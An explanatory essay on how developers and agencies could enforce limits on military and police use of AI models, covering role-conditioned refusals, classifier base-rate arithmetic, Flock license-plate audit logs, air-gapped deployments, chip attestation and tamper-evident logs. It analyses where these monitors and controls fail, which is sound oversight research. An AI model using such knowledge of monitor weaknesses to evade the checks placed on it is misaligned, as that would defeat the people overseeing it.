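A developer can tell a model what role its user has and instruct it to refuse any request outside that role. *Role-Conditioned Refusals* (Klisura, Khoury and colleagues, 2025) tested how well this works for databases. Each model received a question, a description of a database, and a list of the tables and columns that the user's role could see. One role could read everything, and three others had progressively narrower access. The model had to write a database query if the role allowed it and refuse if not.

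The models generally did better when a second model checked the finished query against the permissions. On one of the two test sets, when GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, worked alone, it refused 71 percent of the requests it should have refused. With a checker, it refused 86 percent of them, and about one in nine of its refusals was a mistake. Longer and more complex permissions made every system less reliable.

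Those models are old and small, and current ones would very probably do better. But Klisura and colleagues gave the models a written statement of the user's role and exactly what it permits, which a real request may lack. An ordinary program could work out the right answer from that information, and the researchers graded the models that way. If the rules are that precise, the database can enforce them itself, without a model's judgment.

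The rules on military policing are not very precise. To apply the military-purpose doctrine, a model would have to decide whether an investigation was mainly military, usually without knowing who ordered it or why. Mistaken refusals also hurt the developer, since the D.C. Circuit counted Claude's refusals of government requests as a factor in favor of excluding Anthropic.

### Classifiers and the arithmetic of rare misuse

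A classifier can score requests, answers or both, and block a request or flag it for a person to review. Checking the answer helps because a list of home addresses in Ohio may be more revealing than the question that produced it. But the text of an answer does not show whether a court approved the search.

Even an accurate classifier produces mostly false alarms if misuse is rare. The following figures are an illustration and do not come from a real system. Suppose an agency sends a model 1,000,000 requests, of which 1,000 are outside its permitted role. The classifier catches 95 percent of the forbidden requests and wrongly flags 1 percent of the permitted ones:

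- It correctly flags 0.95 × 1,000 = 950 forbidden requests and misses 50.
- It wrongly flags 0.01 × 999,000 = 9,990 permitted requests.
- Of the 10,940 flags, 950 are right, or about 9 percent.

If each flag takes ten minutes to review, the agency needs about 1,800 hours, roughly a year's work for one person. If the classifier blocked requests instead of flagging them, 9,990 lawful requests would fail, perhaps some during combat.

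A false-alarm rate of 1 percent is not especially pessimistic. Wybitul cites a rate of about 0.5 percent for Constitutional Classifiers, Anthropic's filters for dangerous content. At 0.5 percent, 16 percent of the flags in the illustration would be correct.

Account data can improve the result much more. Suppose a tenth of the requests come from accounts that can open records on Americans, and those accounts make 950 of the 1,000 forbidden requests. If the agency runs the classifier only on those accounts, nearly half of its flags are correct. The agency misses a few more forbidden requests but has far fewer flags to review.

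Checking flagged requests against case data can also help. Suppose reviewers skip any flagged request that includes the number of an open case, and 90 percent of permitted requests include one but only 20 percent of forbidden requests do. About 43 percent of the remaining flags are then correct. However, if people who misuse the model attach case numbers as often as everyone else, the agency catches only 95 of the 1,000 forbidden requests, and the share of correct flags falls back to 9 percent.

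| What reviewers look at | Correct flags | False alarms | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every flag | 950 | 9,990 | 9% |
| Flags from accounts with access to Americans' records | 903 | 991 | 48% |
| Flags without a case number, if misuse seldom has one | 760 | 999 | 43% |
| Flags without a case number, if misuse has one as often as other requests | 95 | 999 | 9% |

So a case number is useful only if it is harder to get for a forbidden search than for a permitted one. The figures for accounts are also somewhat optimistic, because they are based on a classifier that is equally accurate for every account. Analysts who lawfully work on Americans' records would probably set off more false alarms, because their work more closely resembles forbidden work.

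Mass surveillance should be easier to detect than a single improper search, because a program that profiles thousands of people generates thousands of requests, and reviewers only have to notice the pattern. Classifiers are therefore better suited to enforcing a ban on mass surveillance than a ban on helping with individual arrests.

### Recorded purposes in police systems

American police already use a surveillance system from Flock Safety that prompts them for the purpose of each search. The company has installed more than 120,000 license plate cameras, which record 20 billion scans a month, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Thousands of police agencies can search the data and share it with one another. The same search may help solve a murder, support an immigration raid or let an officer stalk someone, so Flock faces much the same problem as a frontier model developer.

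Flock has tried several ways to determine the purpose of a search. In June 2025 it introduced a tool to block searches for impermissible purposes, such as abortion-related searches in states that prohibit sharing that data. The ACLU (2026), a civil liberties group, says the tool accepted even "hehehe" as a reason. Flock later replaced the text box with a menu of acceptable reasons, but the system still could not verify whether an officer had chosen the true one.

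*Flock Safety says it will totally be better* (Rankin and Lauer, 2026) describes the stricter controls Flock announced in August 2026. By January 1, 2027, officers will have to enter a code from their department's records that links each search to a case. Watford reports that officers can skip the code in an emergency, but the system will flag the search for review. A city will also be able to choose the offenses for which outside agencies may search its data. It could allow searches for stolen cars and block those for immigration enforcement, which is close to a role restriction.

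A case code is better evidence than a typed reason, because a supervisor can look up the case. But the code shows only that a case exists, and the license plate may be unrelated to that case. A critic quoted by the Inquirer supports the requirement but thinks the law should impose it, so that the public doesn't have to rely on one company.

Flock's audit tool flags suspicious behavior, such as searching for the same plate under several case numbers, instead of relying on the reason an officer gives for a search. According to Kantra (2026), a Georgia sheriff credited the tool with exposing three former deputies accused of tracking people they knew personally. The same week, the Savannah police department fired six employees over improper searches it had learned about through Flock's audit function.

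These are real successes, but nobody knows how many improper searches went unnoticed. The Washington Post found nearly 50 cases of officers charged with or accused of misusing the cameras. The ACLU points out that these could be 95 percent of the offenders or 5 percent, since no independent evaluator has tested the tool. The Institute for Justice (2026), a law firm suing Norfolk, Virginia, adds that audit records are of little use when there are too few staff to review them.

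Many of the known offenders were also acting for personal reasons, often to track partners or relatives, and their superiors had good reason to punish them. But an agency may itself want to breach a role restriction. The Defense Department told its troops in Los Angeles that crowd control was legal, so an automatic alert to their commanders would probably have changed nothing.

Some controls on data don't depend on users being honest about their purpose. Deleting scans prevents anyone from searching them later, and Flock is cutting its standard storage period from 30 days to seven, although police agencies can choose a longer one. A shared database could also label each record with its origin, as Germany's 2016 ruling would require, and block accounts that have no permitted purpose for that record. Labels would not help if a user uploaded a file from elsewhere, such as one bought from a data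 broker.

### OpenAI's cloud and Claude's closed networks

OpenAI says its arrangement with the Pentagon lets it "independently verify" that the department respects its limits, because OpenAI operates the safeguards around its cloud deployment. By contrast, according to the court record on Claude, Anthropic can neither see nor change a deployed model, because defense contractors run Claude on classified systems that are "air-gapped," or cut off from outside networks.

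| | OpenAI's model, by the company's account | Claude in closed networks, by the court record |
|---|---|---|
| Who runs the safeguards | OpenAI | Anthropic has no access after deployment |
| Can the developer see requests? | OpenAI runs classifiers, but its announcement doesn't explain what its staff can read | No |
| Can the developer change anything remotely? | Yes, it can update the classifiers | No, the department must approve a new version |

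OpenAI's cloud deployment keeps its model off weapons that have no network connection. It probably also lets the company detect a project to build profiles of people with American addresses.

The limit on law enforcement is different because it allows whatever the Posse Comitatus Act and other laws permit. If soldiers ask the model which roads to block, a classifier can recognize the subject, but whether they may legally block those roads could depend on an order the president gave that morning, so "verify" overstates what OpenAI can do about this limit.

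OpenAI also has more technical control than the Pentagon would tolerate from Anthropic. When officials recommended designating Anthropic a supply chain risk, they cited its "ability and necessity to continuously update" its product, which they thought the company could use for subversion. OpenAI updates its classifiers while the Pentagon is using the model. The Pentagon may trust OpenAI more because OpenAI accepted "all lawful purposes," but a serious disagreement might end that trust.

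A closed network lets a military customer test one version of a model and rely on it not to change. Wei and Shu would go further and have the state own the refusal rules and logs, choose the model for each task and give final approval for any action. Commercial models would be replaceable parts. Their design is conceptual, and it would put the agency using the models in charge of the controls meant to restrain it.

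OpenAI's other safeguard is people. Engineers with security clearances help the department use the model, and cleared safety researchers are "in the loop," though OpenAI doesn't explain what that involves. Unlike a classifier, a person can ask a colonel what a task is for and judge whether the answer makes sense.

But a small team cannot review a million requests, and it may see only what the department chooses to show it. A clearance also requires these employees to keep secrets, possibly from their own managers. Asking questions can be risky for the company too. After an Anthropic executive asked another vendor a question, the Pentagon cited it against Anthropic.

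### Hardware

A developer can encrypt a model's weights so that only approved chips can run them. Some chips can also produce a signed statement of which software they are running. An inspector could use this statement to confirm remotely that an agency had not switched off the classifier.

Hardware can also show roughly where a model is running. Light travels about 300 kilometers in a millisecond, so if a chip's reply to a signal arrives within two milliseconds of the signal being sent, the chip must be no more than 300 kilometers away. Such checks could help keep a model out of a foreign army's data center or prevent an agency from moving it to an unapproved network. They could not distinguish military use from police use, because soldiers and police may work in the same city and even share a server.

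A developer has to build these controls in before it hands over the weights, because it cannot control an ordinary downloaded copy afterward. It could also require the chips to renew their permission regularly, which would let it shut off an agency that broke the rules. Few armies would let a foreign company, or even a domestic one, hold such a kill switch.

### Who may read the logs?

A useful log records the account, the request, the data the model opened, the stated purpose and the answer. To make tampering detectable, the system adds a short code, called a hash, to each entry. It calculates the hash from that entry and the previous entry's hash. If someone changes an entry, the hashes no longer match from that point on.

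An outside body, such as a court, can keep a copy of the latest code. The code reveals nothing about the requests, so even someone without a security clearance could hold it and later prove it if the agency rewrote its records. However, the codes can't show that a search was never logged or that a logged purpose was false.

Somebody still has to read the log entries, and NSO said it could see its customers' logs only by asking the customers for them. For classified work, every possible reader has a drawback. An agency's supervisors know the most about a search, but they may have ordered it. The vendor's cleared staff understand the model, but they work for a company that could lose the contract, and the government objects to companies supervising its operations. Inspectors general, judges and congressional committees are more independent, but they usually review only a small share of the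 activity, long after it happened.

An outside court with access to secret records can find problems with a surveillance program, but the public may not learn what they are. One of the FISA court's opinions on Section 702 surveillance reportedly describes "major compliance problems." The government has not released the opinion, and EPIC, a privacy group, is suing to get it. Laperruque (2026), in *Why is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?*, accuses the administration of misusing the program and breaking the law to conceal the misuse.

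To check whether a stated purpose was true, an inspector would have to compare the log with the case file or military order behind the request. This is slow, so inspectors should focus on the accounts where misuse is most likely.

They should also check some requests that the classifier did not flag, because otherwise nobody will know how much it misses. In the illustration, a random sample of 1,000 requests would contain one forbidden request on average, while 1,000 requests from accounts with access to Americans' records would contain nine or ten.
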